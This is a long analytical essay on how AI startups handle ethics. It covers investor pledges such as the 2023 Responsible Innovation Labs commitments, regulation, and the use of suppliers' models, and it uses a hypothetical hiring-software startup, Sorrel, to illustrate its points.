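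Five interviewees mentioned crowdfunding, where the public can buy small stakes online. They liked keeping control of the company, and some liked opening investment to people not rich enough to join a venture fund. Winecoff and Watkins count this as defiance of the usual way to fund a startup. But it was not always difficult. One entrepreneur raised money in $10,000 cheques in a single day and called the crowdfunding campaign the easiest fundraising of their life. Oliver's theory predicts this, since organisations resist more readily when doing so doesn't threaten their survival.

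Wanting to keep control is a legitimate reason to refuse an investor, but it isn't necessarily a matter of ethics. One founder hoped to take her company public, so she ended talks with an investor who wanted a quick sale.

A clearer ethical case came from an entrepreneur who said that some investors liked the company's principles and others were put off by them. At least one investor suggested giving the product away and selling the users' data. The company didn't want to, and looked for investors who shared its values and would accept losing some sales for them. It had also refused requests from clients. If the account is accurate, the company gave up something for its principles, but Winecoff and Watkins do not report what the clients wanted or what the company lost by refusing.

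Not every founder can be selective about investors, and one interviewee called the ability to decline money a luxury. Winecoff and Watkins point out that Black, Latino and female founders raise less money than others, so they probably have fewer chances to wait for an investor who shares their values.

### Privacy law and medical devices

Most of the entrepreneurs welcomed privacy regulation, whereas Hopkins and Booth had found more resistance. One planned to follow parts of the GDPR in the United States, where it did not apply, and expected to have 90% of the work done by the time American rules arrived. Several compared themselves favourably with Facebook.

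Later surveys suggest that this concern for privacy is common. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that asked people in the industry to rank their concerns about responsible AI, and privacy came first in all of them. They link this to the influence of privacy laws. If they are right, the law may have helped create the values that later led founders to welcome it.

The entrepreneurs were much less happy with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices in the United States. All but one of those who discussed its process for medical AI found it legally or financially burdensome, and some thought it favoured large companies the agency already knew. They disagreed about the standard of proof. One thought the FDA required fairly little data, and said customers trusted its approval more than statistics.

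One company gave up on AI that would tell doctors when a medical test was normal, partly because of the FDA. Its representative said that to win approval, the software would have had to rule out every possible problem and do better than any human could. The company eventually moved to a product that she thought would make more money but do less good.

A rule meant to protect patients was part of the reason the company dropped the product, though critics of startups usually attribute such decisions to greed. The standard was high because a false "normal" could send a sick person home without treatment. Only the company's account is available, so it is impossible to know whether the product would have saved lives.

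Other entrepreneurs looked for loopholes or worked where the rules were unclear, and published their results in journals or technical papers to show they were legitimate. Publishing lets other scientists criticise a method, but it doesn't replace a regulator's decision about whether a device is safe to sell.

Winecoff and Watkins offer two explanations for the contrast. Privacy law may have fit the founders' belief in personal autonomy, while the FDA's process conflicted with their belief in free competition. Or the difference may be about resources, since privacy rules apply similarly to everyone, while FDA approval takes special expertise and money. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because it is easier for founders to admire a law that doesn't yet apply to their company than one that stops them from selling their product.

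### How far to trust the accounts

The entrepreneurs admitted some unflattering things, such as using a label they despised, which makes them somewhat more believable. But admitting that your own model is badly tested is much harder than admitting to hype when everyone else in the industry is doing it, and many of the interviewees had trained as scientists or engineers and took pride in their methods. Several complained about companies that faked their AI, but the founders of those companies might have made the same complaint about others.

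Winecoff and Watkins did not inspect the models, read the test results or interview any investors. They published many extra quotations but, to protect the interviewees' anonymity, did not show which ones came from the same person, so readers can't compare a founder's marketing with the same founder's account of testing. To check the central finding, a researcher would need a company's pitch deck and its test records from the same month. At Sorrel, the researcher would compare the claim of "bias-free ranking" with the failed test.

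The researchers say that more interviews might have produced new ideas on every theme. The interviews also took place before the boom that followed ChatGPT.

### Later evidence from startups and investors

Some later interviews point the other way. *Making Transparency Advocates* (2024) describes a workshop meant to encourage people to be more open about how algorithms work. One participant, from an AI startup, said the subject had "not once" come up there. Another, who had also worked at a startup, said money was tight at small companies and legal teams would cover doubtful practices with a disclaimer in the terms of service. If so, these companies were no more careful in-house than in public. But these are only two people, and they were talking about openness with users, which a startup could neglect while still testing its model rigorously.

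Deng and colleagues found a similar problem in finance, recruitment and healthcare, where laws already cover privacy or discrimination. Organisations in these fields often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided the support or expertise to carry it out. Direct evidence is scarce. Of the 161 studies in their review, 106 used interviews, while only three observed and questioned people as they worked and two ran controlled experiments.

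Gene Munster, who runs a venture capital firm in Minneapolis, has since told TechNewsWorld that most funds assume every company they look at is exaggerating. This may protect the funds, but it penalises honest founders. If an investor takes ten points off every accuracy figure, a startup that truthfully reports 87% is treated as if it had reached only 77%, which gives its founder a reason to claim 97% next time.

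Recently, people who raise or follow startup money have said the "AI" label has lost its power. The founder of Gradient Labs, which had just closed an €11.1 million Series A in a week, wrote in The Next Web (2025) that investors now want working demonstrations and customers who will back up the claims. Walker (2026), in *AI Buzzwords in Your Pitch Deck Will Not Cut It*, gives founders similar advice. But a founder who has just raised money has a reason to think investors have become better judges. One of Winecoff and Watkins's interviewees had also noticed a backlash against the overuse of "AI" by 2022, so the label may not be losing its appeal as steadily as these writers suggest. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Allbirds’ 600% stock surge says a lot about how ‘AI washing’ became*, treats the jump in one listed shoe company's share price as a sign of how far AI washing has spread.

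Even if investors do now insist on proof, they mostly want proof that the product works and that customers will pay for it. In a demonstration, they would see that Sorrel's software can rank a thousand applicants in seconds, but not that it shortlists women less often than men.

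## Investors' pledges on responsible AI, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, at least 35 investment firms promised to encourage responsible AI at the startups they fund. Investors could ask a founder for a bias test as easily as they ask for an accuracy figure. Other investors and many founders objected to the pledge. Three years later, there is little public evidence of what it changed.

### How investors can influence a startup

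Investors have the most influence before they invest. During due diligence, a fund can ask to see test results and decline to invest if there are none. It can also put the founders' answers into the contract as warranties, statements of fact that let the fund claim compensation if they are false. After the deal, an investor with a board seat can question a launch or press for a new chief executive.

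Investors' power over startups varies a lot. PRI, a UN-supported network of investors, advises people who put money into venture funds to consider whether a fund sits on startups' boards and how well it gets along with founders and other investors. A single fund seldom controls a startup, though investors together may own most of it, according to Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023).

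Growth targets and the timing of the next funding round can affect a product's ethics even if nobody on the board mentions ethics. Sorrel's founders were short of money, which was part of the reason they launched software that had failed its test. An investor who lent them $330,000 for the repairs would probably have done more for the rejected applicants than one who sent an ethics checklist, although the retailer might still have gone elsewhere.

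Investors also have to check companies carefully. *Due Diligence Dilemma* (2026) examines FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. FTX's investors seem to have overlooked several warning signs, including a lack of proper bookkeeping. Funds that miss such a basic problem are unlikely to notice that an AI company hasn't tested its product for fairness.

### The Responsible Innovation Labs commitments

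The 2023 promise came from Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL), a non-profit coalition of investors and technology executives. Hemant Taneja, who runs the venture capital firm General Catalyst, founded it with two former executives of the payments company Stripe. Taneja argues that technology can both benefit society and earn high returns. He calls this "responsible innovation", and The Information reports that some other venture capitalists have jeered at the idea.

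In mid-2023, a working group met weekly to write guidance for startups and their investors. Responsible Innovation Labs' *Overview* lists founders, investors, academics and staff from Meta, Salesforce and Anthropic among the group's members. The US Commerce Department gave feedback based on its own priorities. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, a former venture capitalist, helped launch the commitments in San Francisco on 14 November. The White House had already obtained voluntary promises from the largest AI developers, but Raimondo said these were not enough on their own, according to Government Technology's *Tech Leaders Release AI Safety Principles With Federal Backing*.

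The signatories, which included General Catalyst, Bain Capital, Insight Partners and Lux Capital, made five commitments:

- to secure support for responsible AI within the organisation, including internal rules and oversight
- to be appropriately open about how they use AI, and to document it
- to forecast the risks and benefits of AI
- to audit and test products for safety
- to keep making improvements

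None of the five pledges includes more money or a later deadline for startups. A separate 15-page protocol explains how to carry them out. It includes suggestions for setting up a responsible-AI team, running safety tests and consulting people outside the company, according to InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups*.

The commitments were not binding. Firms were responsible for enforcing their own, and they did not have to prove that they had complied. Gaurab Bansal, RIL's executive director, hoped that founders and investors would each check whether the other side kept its word. But neither has much reason to complain in public. A founder who criticizes a fund may need its money next year, and a fund that exposes a careless startup lowers the value of its own shares in the company.

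Some earlier descriptions had sounded stricter. RIL's overview called the protocol an "accountability mechanism". In October, Confino reported that signatories would disclose safety evaluations, submit to regular audits and commit to making the improvements. By launch day, Bansal was describing the aim as "a mindset of responsibility", in Axios' *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups* (2023). The investors may have weakened the plan, or the October report may have overstated its terms, since the version Axios described in September only asked firms to consider the commitments during due diligence and to encourage their startups to do the same.

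The department and the investors also seem to have wanted different things. A senior Commerce official told Axios that voluntary commitments could be "a bridge to regulation", but Axios reported that the project was partly meant to head off regulation that might reduce investors' returns. Wagner had warned five years earlier that voluntary ethics could be used this way. A fund that owns parts of hundreds of startups has much more to gain from delaying regulation than any one of those startups.

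### The reaction from founders and investors

PYMNTS reports that some people in AI cancelled meetings with venture capitalists within a day because of the commitments. One chief executive called the signatories a "very helpful list to not accept money from".

Critics thought the investors' statements endangered open-source AI, where developers release a model for anyone to use and change. A rule about auditing and testing suits a company that controls how people use its product, but developers who give a model away don't have that control.

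Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group Fast.AI, objected to the fourth commitment. He said that nobody can ensure the safety of a general-purpose model and that trying to do so would probably make it less safe. His first claim is convincing, because people can put such a model to more uses than any developer could test. It applies much less to a startup whose product does one job. Sorrel, for example, tested whether its software shortlisted men and women at similar rates.

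Critics also predicted regulatory capture, in which an industry's most powerful companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. Large companies can afford to comply with rules that would cripple a small competitor. If an audit cost $60,000 (an invented figure), it would use up ten days of Sorrel's runway, while a company with billions in revenue would hardly notice. The critics had some reason for suspicion, because RIL wrote in its overview that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the effort and were contributing to the protocol. But a person close to the project told Confino that RIL had focused on startups to keep the rules from being written in the largest companies' favour.

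Others doubted that venture capitalists could audit an AI model, or complained that the language focused more on risks to the funds than on helping the industry. *Responsible Innovation Lab*, in the newsletter Ben's Bites, defended the firms' reputations but found the definitions vague and the approach to testing limiting.

Taneja replied on 15 November. He said that open source was important for both competition and security, and that he opposed bad or excessive regulation, including some European proposals. To address the worry about regulatory capture, he promised ways for the government to hear from founders at every stage, not only from companies with a presence in Washington. He also argued that a company's internal governance is different from regulation.

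That distinction is sound, because a startup can adopt a testing rule and drop it later without breaking any law. But it doesn't fully answer his critics, who feared that voluntary standards would become the model for compulsory ones, which is roughly what the Commerce official had hoped for. Taneja's reply also left the commitments unchanged, so their definitions remained vague.

### Andreessen's case against tech ethics

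Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reposted an announcement of the commitments with the words "Absolutely not". A month earlier, he had published a long argument against this kind of project, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). He starts from the claim that economic growth has only three sources: population, natural resources and technology. He thinks the first two are running into limits, so lasting growth has to come from technology.

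He thinks markets are the best way to direct that technology. A sale happens only if buyer and seller both benefit, and a seller who disappoints buyers must improve or close. Markets therefore don't need people to be "perfect, or even well intentioned". If he is right, it hardly matters whether founders live up to their stated ethics, as long as their customers can leave. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology keep about 2% of the value it produces and the rest goes to everyone else.

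He then argues that AI could prevent deaths from disease and car crashes, so slowing it down will lead to deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". He lists "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names of what he describes as a six-decade campaign against technology. He says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. They include regulatory capture, which also worried the founders who attacked the pledge.

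His point about delay deserves to be taken seriously, because nobody counts the patients whom an abandoned medical product would have helped. But a faulty product can also kill, and in the manifesto he counts only the deaths that caution causes.

The argument about markets works best when the buyer is also the person who might get hurt. The women whom Sorrel's software wrongly ranks low don't buy it, so they can't switch to a competitor. Nordhaus's figure is an average across many technologies, so it can't be used to judge whether a particular product is fair.

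The Axios column *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) points out that Andreessen's firm has a written code of ethics and that he sits on the board of Meta, which employs many people in trust and safety. The code is weak evidence of inconsistency, since US rules require registered investment advisers to have one. The board seat is better evidence, though board members don't necessarily agree with everything their company does. Andreessen's firm has not distanced itself from the manifesto. In January 2026 it reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast episode in which the two discuss the essay.

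### The SV Angel letter

On 4 March 2024 the investor Ron Conway and his firm SV Angel released an open letter that almost anyone in the industry could sign. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, the startup accelerator Y Combinator and many young companies. TechTarget counted more than 300 technology companies among them, and the total had reached 701 by August 2026. Davalos (2024) noted in *OpenAI signs open letter to build AI responsibly* that OpenAI signed days after Elon Musk sued it for allegedly putting profit ahead of people.

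Critics said the letter lacked action, and its text supports them. SV Angel's *Build AI for a Better Future* calls on everyone to build AI, deploy it widely and use it to improve people's lives. It says people share a responsibility to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. It does not mention tests, audits or reports, or any use of AI that signatories should refuse to support. It therefore contains no commitment that a signatory could clearly break, and an investor who fully agreed with Andreessen's manifesto could probably have signed the letter.

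Signing requires only a name and an email address. Signatories can also add a statement, and many used theirs to describe their products. The startup Phind, for example, wrote that it makes programmers ten times more productive. Ralph Gootee, co-founder of TigerEye, was one of the few to mention a specific value, calling privacy and security "non-negotiable". The RIL commitments are vague, but a founder could at least ask a signatory when it last requested an audit.

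### What became of the pledges

By early 2024, more than 100 venture funds and other organisations had signed the RIL commitments, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development in Absence of Regulatory Guidance*. The law firm, which advises startups, expected signatories to start asking these companies for risk forecasts, testing plans and evidence of red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. It gave no examples of a fund that had done so.

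At least one signatory, Radical Ventures, which invests only in AI, published a framework for assessing early-stage companies and said it was based on what the firm uses in its own due diligence. The framework is better evidence than a signature, because founders can compare its questions with what the firm asks them. It doesn't show whether a startup has ever lost an investment because of a bad answer.

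General Catalyst used the pledge as a credential. In a statement to the US Senate, Carlson described the firm's defence investments, including its leading role in a €209 million round for Helsing, a German military AI company. Shortly afterwards, Carlson cited the firm's place among the pledge's first signatories. Almost every founder and employee in Sloane and Zakrzewski's German study had described refusing military work as a matter of ethics. Investing in defence doesn't break any of the pledge's five commitments, because none of them covers which uses of AI are acceptable.

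Responsible Innovation Labs has published little about the results. The list of resources in its newsletter includes an April 2024 guide to elections and a June 2025 essay on growth, but no account of what signatories did. There appears to be no public progress report, outside check or withdrawal. Some funds may have changed their questions without telling anyone, and others may have forgotten the pledge.

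Investors can choose to report on their work with companies on responsible AI. For example, World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI Transparency Gap* (2025) shows how individual technology companies responded to three years of pressure on ethical AI from a coalition of investors. Nothing similar seems to exist for startups.

No published study appears to show that any investor pledge changed a startup's product. Such a study would be difficult because funds that sign may already prefer careful founders. Researchers could compare startups that signatories had funded before November 2023 with similar startups backed by other firms. If the share that tested for bias rose from 10% to 30% in the first group and from 10% to 25% in the second, the pledge might explain five points of the first group's rise, and the other 15 would probably have happened anyway. The researchers would also have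 to decide what counts as keeping the pledge, such as whether a single slide is enough to "forecast AI risks and benefits."

### Later tools and contract terms

More recent projects give investors questions to ask startups instead of statements to sign. In December 2025 three organisations that promote responsible or impact investing, ReframeVenture, ImpactVC and Project Liberty Institute, released a due-diligence tool for venture funds. Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) explains that the questions vary with a startup's industry and stage. They cover its data, oversight and dependence on suppliers, including whether it could switch to another AI model. Reframe Venture's *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up* (2025) stresses that the tool is not a form to send to founders. This is sensible, because Sorrel's founders ticked "yes" on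 the retailer's questionnaire before they had tested anything, and an investor would have learned more by asking to see the test.

The same organisations surveyed 56 venture investors between September 2025 and February 2026 and interviewed 30 investors, including some who back venture funds. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports that 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* reports that only 14%, or about eight people, rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risk as good. Only 27% thought their firm had enough expertise. UK Private Capital's *Field Notes from SuperReturn Venture* (2026) reports that fewer than half included responsible AI in due diligence.

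These figures probably overstate how much checking the average fund does, because the organisers sent the survey to their own networks, whose members already care about responsible or impact investing. After 50 replies, they were still hoping for 100. The organisers also offer training in responsible AI, so they have some interest in finding a shortage of expertise. The belief that responsible companies do better is unproven, though it fits the link that Impink found between costly actions and later funding.

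Pressure may also come from limited partners, the pension funds, foundations and other institutions that supply most of a venture fund's money. According to ImpactAlpha's *Investing with AI, investing in AI*, three out of four limited partners in a 2025 survey were concerned about the risks that AI posed across the funds they backed. About half of the 56 venture investors surveyed expected responsible AI to come up the next time they raised money. But limited partners compete for places in the most successful funds, and Pandian and Dunbar, who worked at PRI, heard that some were afraid to raise such issues in case a fund shut them out. Reframe Venture thinks limited partners can now ask for more, because venture funds are finding it harder to raise money. Even so, according to UK Private Capital's report on a large European conference in June 2026, the language of responsible investing "took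 a back seat" to returns and national resilience.

Contracts may end up having more effect than pledges. The latest standard American and British venture contracts contain warranties about how a company governs AI, uses data and complies with regulations, according to Orrick's *Part 1* (2026), a law firm's guide for German startups. Lawyers often start from these documents, so the clauses can reach founders whose investors never signed a pledge. Founders who have to sign a warranty also have a reason to find out whether it is true. Before signing such a warranty, Sorrel's founders would have had to tell the investor about the failed test or risk a claim for compensation.

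However, the compensation would go to the investor, not to the women whom the software ranked too low. Amnesty International USA's *Digitally Divided* (2023) urges venture firms to carry out human-rights due diligence on generative AI. Such due diligence begins with the people a product might harm, even if the harm would cost the fund nothing. An investor checking only for financial risk could decide that Sorrel's applicants were unlikely to sue and approve the launch.

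## Startups built on other companies' models, 2023 to 2026

The due-diligence tool released for venture funds in December 2025 includes a question about whether a startup could switch to another AI model. Many of the small teams that researchers interviewed between 2019 and 2022 were training their own models, so the question would have made little sense to them. Since then, it has become much easier for a startup to build its product on another company's model.

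The startup's software sends text and instructions over the internet to the model supplier, whose computers run the model and return an answer, usually within seconds. Programmers call this kind of connection an application programming interface, or API. The startup does not have to collect or label training data, or hire anyone who can train a model, so a founder may have something to show customers within days. But the startup gives up some control, because the supplier chose the training data, may not disclose it, and can change or withdraw the model later.

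*Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, about three-quarters of whom had experience of developing AI. Of those with experience, 43% used APIs from suppliers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and 50% used Google's cloud AI services. The paper takes this as a sign that teams mainly use ready-made models instead of training their own. But respondents could tick several tools, and other answers imply that about two-thirds trained models in-house, so many companies probably do both.

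### Sorrel's other way out

When Sorrel's software failed its bias test, the founders had three weeks until the launch, and repairing their model would have taken eight. If they had replaced it with a supplier's general-purpose model and instructed that model to score each application against the job description, the change would have taken a week. Sorrel would have spent about $42,000 in that time, compared with $330,000 during the eight-week repair.

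Sorrel runs the test again on the same 400 applications. The new software shortlists 76 of the 200 men (38%) and 68 of the 200 women (34%). The women's rate is 89% of the men's, so the software passes, and Sorrel can launch on time without breaking its own rule. In this case, using a supplier makes it easier for the company to act ethically.

Two months later, the supplier updates the model. Sorrel's engineers haven't changed anything, but on the test applications the software would now shortlist four more men and six fewer women, which is 40% of the men and 31% of the women. The women's rate would be 78% of the men's, so the software would fail. Nobody at Sorrel knows this, because the founders' rule applies only when Sorrel releases software, and Sorrel hasn't released a new version.

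The founders can still make promises about the product, but they can't keep all of them alone.

| Promise | What Sorrel can do itself | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| "We don't sell our software for deciding whom to fire" | Put the limit in contracts and cut off customers who break it | Customers must be honest about how they use it |
| "We test for bias" | Test the shortlists regularly and after every change | The supplier must announce changes or keep the old version available |
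| "We delete applications after 30 days" | Delete its own copies | The supplier must delete its copies too |
| "A person reviews every rejection" | Stop the software from sending rejections automatically | The retailer's staff must read the applications |
| "Our AI learned from fairly collected data" | Ask suppliers about their data and choose between them | The supplier must have collected the data fairly |

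Human review depends more on the customer than on the supplier. If 1,000 people apply and the software shortlists 36% of them, it rejects 640. A recruiter spending three minutes on each rejected application would need 32 hours to review them all, and the retailer bought the software to avoid that work. Sorrel could check whether recruiters are reviewing the rejections by counting how often they overrule the software. If they never do, they may not be reading the applications.

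The promise about training data is the weakest, because Sorrel can only repeat what the supplier has told it. Its founders could leave that promise out, or name the supplier and let readers judge.

The choice of supplier can also test a founder's values. Suppose one supplier deletes applications immediately and another keeps them for 60 days but charges $3,000 a month less. A founder who chose the first to protect applicants' privacy would be paying an extra $3,000 a month to do so, and an investor could check that in the accounts.

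*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) describes a similar division in a real product, a chatbot that gives information to people who may be victims of exploitation. Its developer assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot has no accounts, does not collect IP addresses, resets after two hours of inactivity and has a button for leaving quickly. The organisation could build those features itself, but it had to rely on contracts to limit how long outside companies kept data. Do-Ngoc and Carmel heard this from the developer and do not report checking the contracts.

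### Passing responsibility along

Deng and colleagues point out that a supplier may know little about how its model treats people in real use, while a startup using the model may know little about how the supplier designed it. A supplier that wanted to check its model for bias against job applicants might need records that only Sorrel and the retailer hold. The review borrows the term "accountability horizon" for this problem, in which a company cannot see far enough along the chain of suppliers and customers to tell who is responsible for what.

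People who build products find suppliers' secrecy frustrating. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American product managers, who set a team's priorities and prepare its products for launch. One, called Jack in the paper, complained: "I can't tell what biases went into tuning those machines." He also did not know what values the developers had applied when they added safety limits.

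Jack's complaint is fair, but a startup can test a model without knowing how the supplier trained it. Sorrel's founders can detect bias by counting the women on the shortlists. Without the training data, they will have more trouble working out why the model favors men or predicting how it will treat a group they haven't tested. They can change their instructions to the model or switch suppliers, but they can't repair the model itself.

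Companies can also use the division as an excuse. A technology developer told Do-Ngoc and Carmel that ethics was "always on the applicator of that technology", because its creator cannot know how people will use it. A manager in Baldwin and colleagues' survey said that the company built what clients asked for and "cannot control the end usage". A startup that uses a supplier's model can say instead that it did not train the model. If the supplier and the startup both make these arguments, neither will take responsibility when the software ranks women too low.

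Each excuse is partly true, because a supplier can't test every use of a general-purpose model and a startup can't inspect what the supplier keeps secret. But Sorrel's founders are responsible for testing the rankings, whatever the supplier has done, because they decided to use the model to rank people and can see the shortlists.

Startups can settle some of these questions in their contracts with suppliers, but the survey suggests that developers give this little attention. Baldwin and colleagues asked people whose AI systems used personal data how they prevented leaks. Encryption was the most common answer, and managing outside vendors was the least common. Encryption protects stored files from thieves, but it does not limit what a supplier may do with readable text that a startup sends it.

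### Who makes the decision

Ethics workers at large companies have described product managers as the people who control time and money, but Smith and colleagues found that product managers felt less powerful than that. They saw themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards set by senior leaders, rather than "gatekeepers" who decide what may go ahead. One manager, Peter, assumed that colleagues had already approved the AI tools he used. Another, Jae, said that promotions depended on shipping products. Smith and colleagues ask who ends up making ethical decisions if engineers leave them to product managers, who in turn leave them to their bosses.

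At an early-stage startup, the chain usually ends with a founder, who may also be the product manager. This removes some of the confusion Peter described, but a founder can still assume that the supplier has dealt with the problem.

In *Epistemological Gatekeeping in Technology Startup AI Adoption*, Ruck (2026) argues that in startups with 10 to 100 employees, a few leaders decide which worries about AI to take seriously. A support worker might notice that the software works badly for some customers, an engineer might see odd results, and a salesperson might hear complaints. If nobody puts these observations together, the company has the information but never draws the conclusion. Following the philosopher Miranda Fricker, Ruck calls this "inferential inertia". Colleagues may also dismiss a warning as speculation before a launch, then treat it as urgent once someone has been harmed.

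Ruck's account is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The article is one author's interpretation of 125 earlier works, with no new interviews or data. It concerns startups that adopt AI, which may not sell AI themselves. Some of its main evidence on how technology workers treat ethics comes from large companies, including an interview study with 63 employees of a major AI firm. Ruck also cites a finding that smaller firms are more than twice as likely as larger ones to lack a plan for adopting AI or a team to oversee it. But a company of eight people can hardly have a dedicated team, and may not need one if the founders do the work.

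The article also applies its theory too broadly. Ruck describes replacing an employee with AI, without consulting the people affected, as a failure to credit that employee's knowledge. A founder might respect the knowledge and still be unable to afford the salary. Ruck recommends interviewing startup leaders, which would show whether they dismiss warnings because of who gives them or because they are short of time. Interviewing their employees too would make the answer more reliable, since leaders may not remember warnings they ignored.

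### What people say they do

Smith and colleagues also surveyed 303 people in product jobs, mostly in the United States and Britain. Of these, 77% said that a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" means was a challenge for them or their team. The most common practices were those that one person can carry out without much help:

| Practice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Considering and protecting data privacy | 47% |
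| Taking training in responsible AI | 43% |
| Asking about a model's data or limits | 38% |
| Testing for fairness or bias | 30% |
| Auditing AI tools | 25% |
| Deliberately trying to make the system misbehave | 14% |
| None of the practices | 20% |

These figures cover people who use generative AI at work as well as people who build products with it. Someone who keeps customers' names out of a chatbot while drafting emails could truthfully report that they protect privacy. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how often companies test the AI products they sell.

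Smith and colleagues report that some practices were up to 14 times more likely under supportive conditions. The largest figure, 14.44, is an odds ratio linking having a company policy on generative AI with deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and reading an odds ratio as a ratio of shares exaggerates the difference. If, hypothetically, 5% of people at companies without a policy do this kind of testing, their odds are 5/95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 14.44 gives odds of 0.76 at companies with a policy, which corresponds to a share of 0.76/1.76, or 43%, about nine times as high.

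Nor does the survey show that a policy makes people test. A company that already tests its systems may write a policy describing what it does, and the same person reported both the policy and the testing. The researchers asked about company size but used it only to adjust their estimates, so the paper has no separate results for startups. (Google funded the study, and a large technology company helped to recruit the interviewees.)

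About 135 of the 414 respondents to Baldwin and colleagues' survey worked at a "Startup/Small" company, a category that could include small companies that weren't startups. Among respondents with experience of AI development, those at "Startup/Small" companies and multinationals were the least familiar with ethical principles such as fairness and transparency, while government and academic staff were the most familiar.

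The difference between company types could easily be due to chance. Its p-value was 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but the researchers ran 16 tests. Even if none of the factors they tested made any difference, 16 independent tests would have a 56% chance of producing at least one result below 0.05 (1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 0.56). To allow for this, the researchers used a stricter threshold of 0.0031, and the result was well above it.

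In a related test, people's knowledge of laws and official frameworks, such as the EU's AI Act, did differ by company size at the stricter threshold. People at companies with one to five employees and at companies with more than 100 knew the least, so lack of money alone is unlikely to explain why small firms know less. Large firms may leave the subject to lawyers, while a founder with three employees may never get round to it. But only about 38 people in the survey worked at companies with five employees or fewer. One manager at such a company thought its size was an advantage because it was easy to keep everyone informed.

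Knowing a principle is also different from following it. Sorrel's founders would have said they were extremely familiar with fairness. Of the respondents with AI experience, 68% said they considered ethical principles "always" or "often" in their work, but the paper does not give this figure separately for startups. One AI researcher admitted to lying in the ethics statements of research papers by repeating the same two sentences about there being no risk, and some others may have been less candid. Baldwin and colleagues have published all the responses, so someone else could analyse those from startup staff separately.

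### Have companies improved?

Deng and colleagues reviewed research published between 2019 and August 2025. That research relies mostly on interviews, so it mainly shows how people in the industry describe their work.

In studies from before 2023, people who tested for fairness often described improvising, and some began with a chat at the water cooler. Later studies found more companies with regular tests and jobs devoted to responsible AI. Much of this evidence compares different people in different years, so some of the change may come from whom the researchers interviewed. Emmanuelle Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 people in 2020 and again in 2023. They thought the industry had begun to take AI ethics more seriously, but their impressions are not evidence of what their companies' products did.

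More than 120 of the 161 papers, about three-quarters, also mention that companies do not prioritize responsible AI over other AI work. This doesn't mean that three-quarters of companies fail to do so. Researchers often interview people who work on responsible AI, and these people have more reason than most to think their work deserves a larger budget. Still, the complaint appears in studies from 2019 to 2025, so it has persisted as awareness has grown.

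Deng and colleagues also conclude that startups find it harder than large technology companies to secure support for this work. They cite six studies, at least five of which date from 2020 to 2022. Those five are by Hopkins and Booth, the Finnish group, and Crockett, Sloane and Bessen, each with co-authors. None of the five was designed to compare similar teams at startups and large companies. Bessen's group surveyed only startups, and the two listed companies in Hopkins and Booth's study had no effective fairness test either. The conclusion is believable, since startups have less money and fewer people, but the evidence is old and indirect.

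The research also mostly predates the time when startups could easily build on a supplier's language model. Deng and colleagues say that most of the studies they reviewed do not focus on generative AI, and that it is unclear how well the older findings apply. Some problems are probably harder now. Sorrel can count how many women its software shortlists. If it also used the model to summarize each applicant, somebody would have to notice that the summaries called men "ambitious" and women "helpful", then decide whether the difference was unfair.

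But a startup that doesn't have to train a model saves money, and it could spend some of that money on testing. None of these studies measured whether startups do so.

### Is "gap" the wrong word?

Do-Ngoc and Carmel object to describing this subject as a gap between principles and practice, because "gap" suggests that people start with a clear principle and then fail to carry it out through ignorance, weakness or bad management. They argue that people often work out what a principle means only when they face a particular decision. Developers also make ethical choices that look technical, such as which data to use as a proxy for what they want to measure. If Sorrel's founders told the model to favour applicants who resembled the retailer's longest-serving staff, they might see this as predicting loyalty, but it could shut out anyone unlike the people the retailer hired years ago.

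The paper draws on 14 interviews, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, with people involved in AI systems for fighting human trafficking. Do-Ngoc and Carmel chose this field because nearly everyone in it wants to help victims, so their disagreements were unlikely to come from a lack of commitment. One team was building a tool for asking workers about their conditions. Frontline staff wanted it to collect photographs so they could tell apart workers with similar names, but the team decided that photographs could endanger workers. A general commitment to privacy would not have settled this question in advance.

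People with the same aim also reached opposite conclusions. An investigator referred to as E thought privacy should give way when people were being exploited, and was willing to use any data that might help find them. K, who also built tools for law enforcement, thought identifying individuals made a system much riskier, and accepted that investigators would be able to do less as a result. E's willingness to use the data was consistent with E's beliefs, although an observer using a standard list of principles might say that E had a gap between belief and practice and K did not.

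This is a good reason not to judge founders by an outsider's definition of "fairness" or "privacy", but it is a much weaker defence when they have made a specific promise. Sorrel's founders chose the 80% threshold themselves before they saw results, then launched software that fell below it. Calling this a new understanding of fairness would leave rejected applicants with no standard to hold the company to.

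Some of the 14 interviews also describe ordinary gaps between principles and practice. One participant knew that a tool for detecting forced labour needed long collaboration with the people it would affect, but lacked the money and contacts to arrange it, and lost motivation. Another, who worked in commercial software, said "we still need to drive revenue first". Do-Ngoc and Carmel acknowledge that commercial pressure can plausibly explain why technology companies depart from their principles. Their objection therefore applies less to startups than to the field they studied.

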